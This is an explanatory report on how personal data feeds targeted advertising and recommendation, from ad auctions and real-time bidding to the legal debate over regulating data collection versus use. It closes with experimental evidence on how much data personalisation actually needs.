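# Personal data in targeted advertising and recommendation: does harm come from how much is collected or from how it is used?

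## How do companies turn personal data into targeted ads and recommendations?

Targeted advertising means choosing which ad to show a person based on information about them or about what they are looking at. Recommendation uses much the same technique to choose the other things a person sees on the screen, such as the order of posts in a feed, the next video, or the products on a shop's front page. Both use personal data, which is any information that relates to a person who is or can be identified, including what a company infers about them. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) traces the first online banner ad to 1994. It reports that digital advertising in the United States reached $257.7 billion in 2023 and made up about 67% of the country's advertising revenue.

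Some companies earn almost all their revenue from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue (98%) from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day that September, so Meta earned about $17 from advertising per daily user over the three months.

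Some critics of targeted advertising and recommendation object to companies collecting so much data about so many people, however it is used, while others object only to particular uses. Following the argument requires knowing roughly how companies turn the data into ads and recommendations.

### Where the data come from

People provide some data themselves, such as a name, age or email address, but platforms collect far more by recording what people do. Meta says its recommendation systems weigh signals such as whether someone watches a video to the end, likes a post, or clicks away after a few seconds.

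Platforms also observe what people do on other companies' websites and apps. Suppose a shoe shop wants to know whether its Instagram ads sell shoes. It adds a few lines of Meta's code to its web pages. When a visitor's browser loads a page, the code runs and sends Meta a message with the page, what the visitor did there (viewed a product, filled a basket, paid), the time, and an identifier, such as a scrambled email address or the contents of a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. Meta compares the identifier with its accounts and, if it finds a match, adds the visit to that user's record. Many apps contain ready-made software that does the same, and a shop's server can also send the message without using the browser.

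Offsite data records what people do on other companies' websites and apps, and those companies send it to an advertising platform. MediaPost's *Meta Opens Next Phase Of Ad Transparency* gives a visit to a favourite sports website as an example of what may inform Meta's ad models.

The shop learns how many sales followed its ads. It can also aim new ads at people who visited its site, or at a "lookalike audience" of strangers whose records resemble its customers'. Meta gets more examples of who bought what after seeing which ad, which it needs to predict sales on other companies' websites.

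Companies can also buy data from brokers, which gather and sell data about people who are not their customers. Mobilewalla, an American broker, does not collect data directly from consumers, according to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). It buys location data and phone numbers from other brokers, and it has gathered more data from advertising auctions.

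The remaining data are inferred, meaning that someone works out what a person did not disclose from data that they or others did. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) gives the example of a person who often visits websites about cars and soccer, and whom a company profiles as a male sports enthusiast. When this person books a flight to Amsterdam, they get an ad for tickets to a match of the local club, Ajax, although they never stated their sex or hobbies. The guess may be wrong, but an advertiser profits as long as such guesses are right more often than chance.

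### One ad auction, step by step

When someone opens or refreshes Instagram, an automatic auction fills the ad space, but most of the sorting has already happened. Meta (2024), in an overview of its profiling techniques required by EU law, describes software that continuously checks, ranks and indexes tens of millions of ads before any request for an ad arrives. The system then keeps only the ads whose advertisers chose an audience that includes the viewer, for example by age, location or predicted interests.

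The surviving ads compete on a score with three ingredients, which Instagram sets out on a help page for users: the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. Quality reflects, among other things, how often people hide the ad and whether it uses clickbait. Leave quality equal, and the core of the calculation is one multiplication:

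value of one showing = bid per sale × predicted probability of a sale

The shoe shop bids $20 per sale, and the system predicts a 0.5% chance that this viewer will buy. Showing the ad once is worth $20 × 0.005 = $0.10. A rival sock shop bids $5 per sale and has a predicted chance of 1%, so showing its ad once is worth $5 × 0.01 = $0.05. The shoe shop wins, although its ad is half as likely to produce a sale.

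If the platform also learns from offsite data that the viewer bought running shoes from another shop yesterday, the predicted rate for the shoe ad drops to 0.1%. Showing that ad is then worth $0.02, so the sock ad wins, even though neither advertiser changed its bid.

The effect adds up over many viewers. If 1,000 people have an average 0.5% chance of buying the shoes and the platform knows only that average, the shoe shop wins all 1,000 showings, which are worth $100 to it. A fuller record might let the platform distinguish 100 people with a 4.1% chance from 900 with a 0.1% chance, while everyone's chance of buying the socks stays at 1%. The average for shoes is still 0.5%, but the shoe shop now wins only the showings to the 100 likely buyers, worth $0.82 each, and the sock seller wins the other 900, worth $0.05 each. The showings are now worth $127 to the advertisers who win them, even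 though the people, ads and bids are the same. How much of the extra $27 reaches the platform depends on its pricing rule and on how many advertisers compete. These figures are invented, and only measurement can show how large such gains are in practice.

The predictions come from models that use a lot of data about each person. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta runs for ads on Facebook. Its inputs cover the user, the ad, past interactions between the two, and the context, such as the time and device. The user data includes a chronological list of past actions, with the time, type and item for each. In the experiments, these lists contained 500 to 5,000 actions per person.

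A large model can't process thousands of a user's actions in the milliseconds before an ad must appear. Meta therefore runs the large model in the background, whenever a user does something especially informative, and stores the result as a compressed numerical summary of that person. During the auction, a much smaller model combines this summary with the user's latest actions to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that showing an ad will lead to a sale. These probabilities affect both the ranking and the price, so they must be accurate as well as correctly ordered. For example, about five of every 1,000 showings rated at 0.5% should end in a sale.

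Winning ads join a queue, and some never appear because the user stops scrolling. Whatever the user does with the ads that do appear becomes data for the next prediction.

### Real-time bidding

Meta holds this auction inside its own systems. Advertisers specify an audience and a price, and Instagram promises not to give them information that personally identifies users without their permission. News sites and weather apps usually have no such system, so they sell their ad space on an exchange. Real-time bidding is an automatic auction for one ad space, in which the exchange sends details about the viewer to many possible buyers.

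When a reader opens an article, the site sends the ad exchange a description of the reader and the empty ad space, which the exchange forwards to bidders as a "bid request". Each bidder's software estimates what the reader is worth to its clients and submits a price. The winner's ad appears in the time the page takes to load. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, no hard rule fixes which details go into the request. Buyers have pressed publishers to include as much as possible, especially location and browsing data, since a fuller description raises the price of the space.

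The losing bidders in an auction receive the reader's details along with the winner. The FTC says there may be dozens of losing bidders per auction, and some popular exchanges handle tens of billions of auctions a day. Few, if any, technical controls stop losing bidders from keeping the data.

Mobilewalla kept data from ad auctions even when it had no winning bid, the FTC alleged in December 2024. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the company allegedly retained the device's exact coordinates, a time stamp and its advertising identifier, a code that stays with the phone from one auction to the next. One record gives a single location, but a few hundred with the same code show where somebody sleeps, works and sees a doctor. The exchanges' terms forbade keeping such data. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations, but the final order bars Mobilewalla from collecting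 auction data for any purpose other than taking part in the auctions, the FTC announced. It is hard to know how many other losing bidders keep the data, because controls on the practice are missing.

### How a feed gets its order

A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will respond to and orders content or products accordingly. Meta uses the same four steps for its feeds as for its ads: list what is available, gather signals about the user and the items, predict responses, and compute a score. In a feed, however, no advertiser bids, and the platform itself decides how much each kind of response is worth.

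The system has too many posts to score each one carefully, so it narrows them down in stages. For Explore, the part of Instagram that suggests posts from unfamiliar accounts, Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) lists retrieval, two rounds of ranking and a final reranking. One tool for retrieval, the rough first cut, is a "two towers" network. One half turns the user's record into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for each post. The system then picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. It can calculate the posts' numbers in advance, so this step takes little computing power. X, formerly Twitter, draws candidates both from the accounts a user follows and from a global pool, then ranks them together.

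Slower and more accurate models then predict, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to click, like, share, or ask to see less of the kind. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one number. As the notes *Instagram Explore* describe it, the system multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, adds the results for welcome responses and subtracts those for unwelcome ones. With three responses that gives:

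score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − w₃p₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted probabilities of a click, a like and a "see less", and the company chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. According to its documentation on Mintlify, X's published code uses the same kind of formula, with negative weights for blocking, muting or reporting an author.

Invented numbers show what the weights do. Let a click count 1, a like 5 and a "see less" 20. A lurid post has a 30% chance of a click, 2% of a like and 1% of a "see less", and scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. A friend's holiday photo, at 12%, 5% and 0.2%, scores 0.12 + 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.33 and goes on top. If the company now counts clicks alone, the lurid post wins by 0.30 to 0.12. It holds exactly the same data about the user as before. Platforms adjust such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does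 it tell us?*

### Behavioural and contextual advertising

Contextual advertising targets ads based on what a person is looking at or asking about now, without needing a record of that person. Everyone who opens an article on marathon training, or searches for running shoes, gets the shoe shop's ad. Behavioural advertising targets ads based on a record of the person's past activity, so someone who read the marathon article still gets the shoe ad the next morning while reading about mortgage rates.

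In practice, companies mix the two kinds of targeting. The ad model that Xiong and colleagues describe uses both the current context and thousands of past actions. Contextual ads can also involve collecting personal data. If the marathon site sells its ad space through real-time bidding, the bid request can send the reader's location and identifier to every bidder, including those that only wanted to know the page's topic.

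### Collection, use and volume

Collection means obtaining and keeping personal data. Use means what a company then does with the data, such as choosing an ad, ranking a feed, setting a price or training a model. Zuiderveen Borgesius divides behavioural targeting into collection, storage, analysis, disclosure and targeting. Here, the first two count as collection, and analysis and targeting count as use. Disclosure is both, since a site that sends out a bid request is using its data, and every bidder that keeps a copy is collecting it. Two rules of EU law loosely follow this division. Purpose limitation restricts reuse for incompatible purposes, and data minimisation restricts how much a company may gather and keep for a given purpose.

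"How much" is itself ambiguous. The volume of data has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many individuals the data cover | 3.64 billion daily users of Meta's apps (Xinhua) |
| Kinds of data | How many different things a company records about each person | Profile details, clicks, purchases, location |
| Length of history | How much of a person's past the record covers | 500 to 5,000 actions per user in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues |
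| Time kept | How long the data survive before deletion | No single period: Meta decides case by case |
| Number of holders | How many companies have a copy | Potentially dozens after one real-time auction (FTC) |

The period that a person's data covers is different from how long a company keeps that data. A company that records one afternoon of browsing and stores it for ten years still has only an afternoon of history. If a company adds to the record daily and deletes each entry after two years, it has a rolling two-year history.

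A change that reduces one dimension can also leave others the same or increase them. If a shop removes Meta's code from its pages, Meta holds fewer kinds of data about the shop's visitors and one fewer company has a record of their visits, but Meta's user count and deletion schedule don't change. If a website leaves the ad exchanges and sells its ads through one large platform, fewer companies receive its readers' details, but the platform may hold more data about those readers.

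## Why do some hold that only misuse matters, and others that collection is itself a harm?

Privacy rules have covered collection, storage and use since at least 1980, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued its privacy guidelines. In the early 2010s, several scholars and technology executives began arguing that the law should focus less on collection and more on use.

The fullest statement of this view is *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and executives that advises the US president. It recommended that policy focus more on the actual uses of data and less on collection and analysis. PCAST defined a "use" as a specific event that can harm somebody, in which a program acts on data or on the results of analysing them. Under this definition, storing a woman's purchase history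 and calculating from it that she is probably pregnant are not uses, but refusing her a job because of that calculation is. This is narrower than the ordinary definition, which would count the calculation as a use.

Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive and a member of PCAST's working group, made much the same case that spring in "Privacy Pragmatism", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The argument has three premises: companies can no longer avoid collecting the data, people can't meaningfully consent to this, and the same record may be harmless or ruinous depending on how someone uses it.

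### Is mass collection unavoidable?

Sensors illustrate PCAST's case. A camera pointed at a front door also films people walking past, and engineers often have good reasons to capture more data than a device needs. Nobody can tell in advance what such data will reveal, because the method for analyzing them may not exist yet or may depend on a second set of data. PCAST also doubted that deletion works, since copies spread, and advised policymakers to assume that data are permanent once they exist.

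Bedoya and Vladeck (2014), of Georgetown University's law school, replied that companies choose to collect data, often at considerable expense. A face recognition system can't identify anyone until somebody builds a database of faces. Facebook enrolled hundreds of millions of users in one without asking, while Google let users opt in. Shops had to buy equipment to track customers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals. When regulators in Ireland and Hamburg objected to Facebook's database, the company had to delete the faceprints of EU citizens, which counts against the view that data are permanent.

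For advertising, Bedoya and Vladeck have the better argument. Clicks and purchases are data that someone designed a system to record. Shops, for example, choose to put Meta's code on their pages. PCAST concedes that excessive collection of this kind is recognisable, in principle, when it happens. PCAST may be right about cameras, but its argument about them doesn't show that an ad platform has to keep a user's last 5,000 actions.

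The unpredictability of data is also a problem for rules on use because, as Bedoya and Vladeck point out, lawmakers can't ban a harmful use that nobody has thought of. PCAST's answer is to write rules about outcomes. A ban on improperly disclosing health information, for example, applies however a company obtained it, including by methods that don't exist yet. US law has prohibited job discrimination based on DNA since 2008, whatever technique an employer uses to read it. Such rules work where society already agrees that the outcome is wrong.

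### What does the failure of consent show?

Landau (2015), writing in *Science*, cites a 2008 estimate that the average reader would need 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks, to read the privacy policies of every website she visited. Refusing is often impractical too. Landau quotes the law professor Fred Cate, who observed that a company can always get a high rate of consent by making it a condition of opening an account.

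Cate and Mayer-Schönberger described notice and consent as overused in *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data* (2013). That December, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Mayer-Schönberger gave a speech praising Cate's plan to regulate use instead. He complained that fixing purposes at the moment of consent hinders valuable reuse of data, for example in health and education.

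Hardly anyone on the other side defends the notices as they are. But *Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie also published in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that consent supports other rights, such as seeing one's data, checking their accuracy and seeking redress, and that removing consent would weaken those rights too.

The failure of consent is a good reason to stop relying on users clicking to agree, but it doesn't justify leaving collection unregulated. A legislature can limit what companies collect without asking users to agree to anything, just as it can ban a use. PCAST instead proposed that organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Consumer Reports publish privacy profiles and check apps against them, so that a user would choose a profile only once.

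### Databuse

The premise that the same record can help or hurt is hard to dispute. In PCAST's example, location tracking can improve public transport but also expose where individuals go. Large collections of health records can lead to better treatment, or to someone being denied a job or insurance.

Wittes and Bennett (2014), in *Databuse and a Trusteeship Model of Consumer Protection*, built a legal standard on this idea. They find "privacy" too vague to guide lawmakers and propose protecting people from "databuse", which is the malicious, reckless, negligent or unjustified handling, collection or use of a person's data against that person's interests and without their knowing consent. A company would have duties somewhat like a trustee's, including keeping the data secure, being honest about what it does with them, and never using them against the customer.

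Some who hold that only misuse matters judge each use of data by who gains. When a bank scans payments for signs of fraud, both the bank and the customer benefit. Advertising is their standard example of a use that benefits the company and leaves the customer neither better nor worse off. They argue that the law should step in when the company gains at the customer's expense, breaks a promise or stores data carelessly.

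Whether advertising is neutral depends on the ad. An ad offering an expensive loan to someone whose record suggests desperation is less neutral than an ad for running shoes. The standard also covers only companies that people deal with directly. Wittes and Bennett exclude data brokers, so it doesn't apply to a company that loses an ad auction but keeps the reader's location data it received while bidding.

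Their evidence that people accept the bargain is that hundreds of millions keep using free services funded by ads. The finding that almost nobody reads the terms weakens this evidence. Bedoya and Vladeck also offer counterexamples. In 2011, people learned that software from the company Carrier IQ was sending data from their phones, in some cases including the contents of text messages. It was a diagnostic tool for phone networks, and none of the customers could point to a financial or physical injury. They were furious anyway, and within weeks the network operator Sprint announced it was disabling the software on 26 million devices. People evidently object to some collection before anything bad comes of it, though the outcry doesn't show how many would give up a free service to avoid it.

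In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) criticizes the special protection that many laws give to "sensitive" categories such as health or religion. Companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, so he argues that lawmakers can't tell what needs protecting by looking at the data alone. He wants protection to be proportionate to the harm and risk of "data collection, use, and transfer". His title could serve as a slogan for regulating use, but he includes collection in that list, as Wittes and Bennett do in their definition of databuse. Neither text supports the view that collection never matters.

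### What can go wrong before the company uses the data?

Brookman and Hans, in *Why Collection Matters*, list five dangers that begin when a company obtains data:

- Outsiders may steal the data.
- An employee may snoop, like the Google engineer who looked through several minors' chats and call logs.
- The company may later adopt a use that its customers dislike.
- A government may demand access.
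- People who feel watched may become reluctant to try out new ideas or take controversial positions.

Brookman and Hans then consider how far a company's internal rules could prevent each of these risks. The company fully controls only whether it puts the data to an unwelcome new use, and a later owner may decide differently. Good security makes theft and snooping less likely but can't rule them out. A company can fight a government's demand for data and still have to comply. Internal rules also do little to make customers feel less watched, because customers can't see them.

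A defender of use regulation can answer that most of these dangers still end in somebody using the data, whether a thief, a snooping employee or the police. That's correct, but it doesn't help much in choosing a law, because a rule about how Meta may use its records won't stop a thief, and a government can exempt itself. If Meta never collected a record, nobody can take it from Meta. So someone can accept that all the injury comes from use and still want limits on collection, because they protect against people the use rules don't reach.

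The feeling of being watched can change what people do even if nobody ever looks at the data. Brookman and Hans compare it to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, but they give no measurements of the effect. The effect also depends on what people believe, so if a company quietly stopped collecting data, its users might go on censoring themselves.

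They conclude that people have a real interest in limiting collection, but that this interest doesn't always outweigh a company's reasons for wanting the data.

### Who would enforce rules on use?

Anyone with some technical skill can check whether a web page contains Meta's code, but Meta processes the data on its own servers. PCAST acknowledged that analysis may be invisible from outside the company, and *Data Minding* adds that regulators already struggle to police misuse and never hear of most leaks. It is also hard for outsiders to see how data from ad auctions is used, as the allegations against Mobilewalla suggest.

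Mundie proposed a "wrapper" around personal data that would control what programs could do with them. He took the idea from the software locks that record companies once put on music files. MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Thinks DRM Can Solve the Privacy Problem* (2013) reports that many companies dropped those locks because they were unpopular and didn't work. PCAST was more hopeful, noting that intelligence agencies, banks and drug companies already had systems for controlling how their own staff used data. An ad exchange has less control over dozens of outside bidders, who may profit from keeping a copy, than a bank has over its own staff. PCAST also warned that anyone who can display data can copy them without the protections. It raised this as an objection to relying on deletion, but the objection applies equally to wrappers.

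Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, sees bans on collection as a way of controlling use. In a column for *Slate*, summarised by the IAPP, he argues that such bans can keep institutions from basing decisions on certain knowledge. A lender that never learns an applicant's religion can't easily hold it against her, although it may be able to guess it from other data. It is also much simpler for a regulator to check whether the application form asks about religion than to work out why the lender said no.

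Governments can also repeal rules on use after the data exist. Bedoya and Vladeck's example is the US census. In 1942 Congress removed its confidentiality protections, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The government later detained many of them in camps. The bureau's role stayed hidden until 2000. But a general preference for collecting less wouldn't have helped, because a census has to record where people live. A limit would have had to cover race or ancestry specifically.

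In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) calls the campaign for regulating only use a lobbying effort by US business. He says his guess is that companies have noticed how easily use rules change and expect to loosen them gradually once they hold the data. The industry's involvement is documented. PCAST's working group included Mundie and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and Microsoft sponsored a series of discussions on alternatives to consent in 2012. That is a reason to read the arguments closely, though it doesn't refute them. Mundie's plan would also have required registration and audits for organisations that use personal data, which *Data Minding* calls "draconian" and which businesses would be unlikely to lobby for.

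### An economic model of collection and security

Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot (2022), in *Digital Privacy*, model a business that stores a share *s* of what its users do. If average activity is *a*, it holds *sa* units of data per user. The data improve the service, but they also attract "adversaries", outsiders who exploit the data against users' interests. An adversary gains more when there are more data to take, and pays more to get in when the business chooses a higher level of security, *C*. In the simplest version of the model, the number who find it worthwhile is:

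adversaries = sa / C

Each adversary does harm in proportion to the data stored about a user, so the total is:

harm per user = (sa)² / C

If the business stores twice as much data while users behave as before, the harm quadruples, because twice as many adversaries each find twice as much data. Security would have to quadruple to bring the harm back to its original level.

Users cut back when they see the risk growing, which gives the business some reason to be careful. Fainmesser and colleagues show that it may still collect more or less data than is best for society. In their model, requiring only better security can leave users worse off, because better security makes collection more profitable and the business may then gather more data. The danger is greatest for businesses that earn about equally from users' activity and from their data. The researchers place ad-funded companies such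 as Facebook and Google between businesses that earn mainly from activity and those that earn mainly from data. One policy that restores efficiency combines a minimum level of security with a tax on the amount of data stored, although they admit that this amount would be difficult to measure.

This result is theoretical, and "protection" here means keeping outsiders away from the data. The model includes no limits on what the business itself may do with the data. The result gives a reason to regulate collection as well as security, but it can't show whether good rules on use would make limits on collection unnecessary.

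### Contextual integrity

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, called contextual integrity. It compares each flow of information with the norms of the setting the information comes from. A flow has five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is sent, such as in confidence or for sale. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

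Suppose a customer gives a shoe shop her address, and the shop passes it to a courier, as she expects. If the shop also tells Meta what she bought, the recipient and the terms have changed. Nissenbaum's test requires a justification for that change, even though the shop shares very little data and the only result may be an ad for socks. A hospital may hold a large file on a patient and still pass the test, as long as the file stays with the people treating her.

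People on different sides have borrowed Nissenbaum's idea. PCAST cites her in support of controlling use. Wittes and Bennett cite her work and conclude that a hardware store may study a customer's purchases to offer him a discount on a drill, since customers expect that. The Obama administration's 2012 list of consumer privacy principles included "respect for context". PCAST thought the wording too narrow because it covered only data that consumers provide. It pointed out that companies infer much of what they know later, sometimes after the data have been passed on several times.

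The main difficulty is deciding what the norms are. After decades of online tracking, people may expect it just because it's everywhere. Nissenbaum answers that a common practice can still be wrong if it works against the people involved or the purpose of the setting. People can still disagree about whether tracking does either, since a publisher might say that it pays for the news and a reader might say that it discourages reading.

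### Amount and use side by side

Bedoya and Vladeck call the choice between limits on collection and limits on use "something of a straw man", because a law can contain both. They accept, for instance, that a ban on medical profiling could have stopped the retailer Target from identifying which customers were pregnant, even though it would still have recorded their purchases.

Both small and large amounts of personal data have been used in benign and harmful ways. In the table below, the benign examples come from Wittes and Bennett and the harmful ones from Bedoya and Vladeck. "Little" refers to the amount known about each person, since the census covered a whole country. The examples show that a small record can do great damage and a large one can be useful. They don't show how common each combination of amount and use is, or whether holding more data makes harmful uses more likely.

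| | Benign use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| **Little data** | UPS processes a customer's details to deliver a parcel | The Census Bureau told the War Department in 1942 which blocks Japanese Americans lived on |
| **Much data** | Google Maps combines location data from many phones to show drivers where traffic is heavy | Data brokers compiled lists of vulnerable people, including "Suffering Seniors", who had cancer or Alzheimer's disease |

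## Does more data make targeting work better, and where do the gains fall off?

Companies usually justify collecting a lot of personal data by saying that it makes ads and recommendations more relevant. Two large experiments support this, at least for the choice between using a kind of data and not using it. But when a person's record is already long, the gain from each addition shrinks quickly, although researchers have yet to find a general point where it reaches zero.

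### Taking personal data away

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, ran an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online shopping platform. According to a 2023 summary of the same title from USC Marshall, one of Sun's business schools, about half kept the usual home page, where an algorithm chose products using their demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other half, the algorithm chose products without any personal data.

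The recommendations became far less varied. The Chinese business school CKGSB (2024), where Sun is a professor, reports that the number of different products recommended on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and 1,000 products from leading brands took 90% of the slots. The click-through rate dropped by 75.3%, page views by 33.6% and the value of sales by 81.1%.

The 81% drop almost certainly covers only sales made through Alibaba's home-page recommendations, although neither the paper's abstract nor the two schools' summaries say so explicitly. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of customers and the same change to the home page. Customers who lost personalised recommendations searched more and bought more through search. For their total purchases to fall by 81%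 even so, the home-page recommendations would have to have produced more than 81% of those purchases beforehand. That is hard to believe on a platform where search is one of the two main ways of finding products.

Customers made up for part of the loss by searching. In categories such as clothing, the home page showed 90% fewer products, and customers searched for 9% more. They also typed longer, more specific queries. Like contextual advertising, a search engine needs less personal data than a recommender, because the customer's words already describe what they want.

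Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales value after the ban and leading sellers lost 79%, according to CKGSB. The loss for leading sellers makes it hard to accept USC Marshall's statement that the ban had no significant effect on large merchants. Newer customers cut back the most, perhaps because they were less used to finding products for themselves. Yuan and colleagues report that experienced customers adapted better.

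The experiment restricted the use of personal data, not its collection. It compared using all of the data with using none, so it can't show whether a tenth of each customer's record would have worked nearly as well. Three of the five authors worked at Alibaba, and an earlier version of the paper, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020), lists a fourth as working there.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower change on more than 70,000 Facebook and Instagram ad campaigns during one week in autumn 2021. Meta normally uses offsite data on purchases to aim these ads at likely buyers. For the comparison, it aimed the same ads at likely clickers, because it can observe clicks without offsite data. Each version received 5% of the campaign's audience and budget. Within each group, the researchers withheld the ad from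 a random tenth of people. Comparing their purchases with those of the rest of the group shows how many sales the ad caused, rather than how many buyers happened to see it.

With purchase data, the median campaign gained 26.2 extra customers per $1,000 spent. An "extra" customer is someone who wouldn't have bought without the ad, though they may have bought from the company before. Switching to click data lost a median of 6.2 of these customers, leaving about 20, and the cost of each rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. About one campaign in ten would have done better with click data. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that a system trained on purchases sometimes picks people who were going to buy anyway.

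They also conclude that losing offsite data hurts small advertisers more. Per $1,000 spent, the median small advertiser lost 17.6 customers and the median large one lost 3.8. But the small advertisers' ads were much more effective to begin with, and their costs rose by a smaller percentage, 28% compared with 39% for large advertisers.

The 31% isn't the full value of offsite data to Meta's advertisers. The click predictions still used some inputs derived from other companies' sites and apps, because removing them all was impractical. Doing so might have raised costs further. The experiment also shows what happens when one advertiser gives up the data while its rivals keep theirs. If all advertisers lost the data at once, ad prices and targeting methods would change as well, and the effect could be larger or smaller.

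Wernerfelt and one co-author worked at Meta during the research, and the co-author owns Meta stock. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block its findings.

### How much of one person's record does a recommender need?

Researchers have studied smaller cuts in data mostly with public datasets of film ratings and music listening. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) used data from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. They gave the recommender all the ratings from 70% of these users. For each of the others, they supplied between 1 and 100 ratings and tested the recommendations against ratings they had held back.

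They scored the results with a common measure called NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the films a person likes best are nearer the top of the list. One of their two methods finds users with similar ratings and recommends what those users liked. With ratings picked at random, it scored as follows (the last column is calculated from their scores):

| Ratings supplied per person | NDCG | Gain per added rating |
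|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.681 | |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.0055 |
| 15 | 0.762 | 0.0024 |
| All available | 0.777 | |

The method kept 98% of its score when given 15 ratings, on average 21% of those available. The second and third ratings each added about eight times as much as the eighth to fifteenth.

The other method, matrix factorisation, describes every user and every film with a short list of numbers. It scored 0.793 both with a single rating and with all of them. But the system had already learned from other people's full records which films tend to get high ratings, and that alone produces a decent ranking. Its guesses of the exact rating a person would give got worse with fewer ratings.

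Some individuals also had large losses that the averages don't show. People with few ratings had especially unpredictable results, probably because a sample from a short record can easily misrepresent someone's taste.

Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, dropped the assumption that everyone needs the same number of records. They looked for the smallest part of each person's history that would preserve a chosen share of recommendation quality. Their new method starts with the whole history and repeatedly removes the record whose loss damages the ranking least, until removing another would push quality below the target. They compared it with methods that start with nothing and add the most useful record each time.

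When a 2% loss of quality was acceptable, a simple recommender needed only 15.5% to 49.1% of the records, depending on the dataset, and EASE, a more accurate one, needed 49.3% to 67.3%. When no loss was acceptable, EASE needed at least 97.8%. The amount of data that is "necessary" therefore depends on the quality target someone chooses, and a two-point change in that target can double it.

People with long histories could usually do without a larger share of their data. But that share varied a lot among people with equally long histories, which the researchers attributed to some tastes being harder to predict than others.

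The system must have all the records before it can identify which ones it doesn't need. The method can therefore help a company decide what to delete or what to use in each prediction, but not what to avoid recording in the first place. Results for films and songs also may not carry over to ads, where the event that matters, a purchase, is much rarer.

### Does training data stop being useful?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) found no general point at which a larger training set stops helping. The tests covered 11 public datasets, ten combinations of software and algorithm, and samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions, such as ratings. In about three-quarters of the test series, the largest sample produced the best recommendations. However, data from the music service Last.fm gave poor results even at 100 million interactions.

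Abdou describes the improvement as close to linear, which would mean that each additional record helps about as much as the one before, but the evidence for that is thin. To compare the series, Abdou rescaled each one so that its smallest sample and lowest score became 0 and its largest sample and highest score became 1. Any series that rises steadily will then start in one corner of the chart and end in the opposite one, whatever its shape in between. A curve would differ most from a straight line in the middle, where fewer than a quarter of the points fell close to the line. The study is good evidence that the gains continue, but it doesn't reliably show how fast they shrink.

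It also can't separate the effect of more people from that of longer histories. Abdou kept each user's share of the sample constant, so larger samples generally contained more records per user.

Companies that buy more computing power can also use more training data. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) carried out about 600 training runs to find the best way to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. The runs were done for the company Unbox AI and used records of shopping behaviour. According to the fitted law, a company with ten times the budget should make its model about four times as large and train it on about 2.4 times as many events. Each shopping history was fixed at 256 events, so the additional data came from more histories, not longer ones.

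### Longer histories at Meta and LinkedIn

The companies' own tests show the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues gave Meta's ad model histories of 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 actions per user, and its prediction error fell with each doubling.

LinkedIn built a similar model to order the posts in its feed. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried histories of 32 to 1,024 posts, more layers in the model, and longer numerical descriptions of items. Lengthening the history improved predictions most consistently. They explain this by saying that a longer history adds new information and more examples to learn from, while a larger model only has more capacity to process the same information.

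Both teams found that the gains follow a logarithm: each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same improvement. Xiong and colleagues write this as:

change in error = −α log₁₀ C + β

Here C is the amount of computation spent on users' histories, α measures how steeply the error falls, and β is a constant. At LinkedIn, a tenfold increase in training computation raised one measure of accuracy by about 0.0093. That measure is the probability that the model ranks a post the member lingered on higher than one they didn't.

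These laws describe computation rather than the number of records, but the two are closely related. For a model of a given size, LinkedIn's training computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history.

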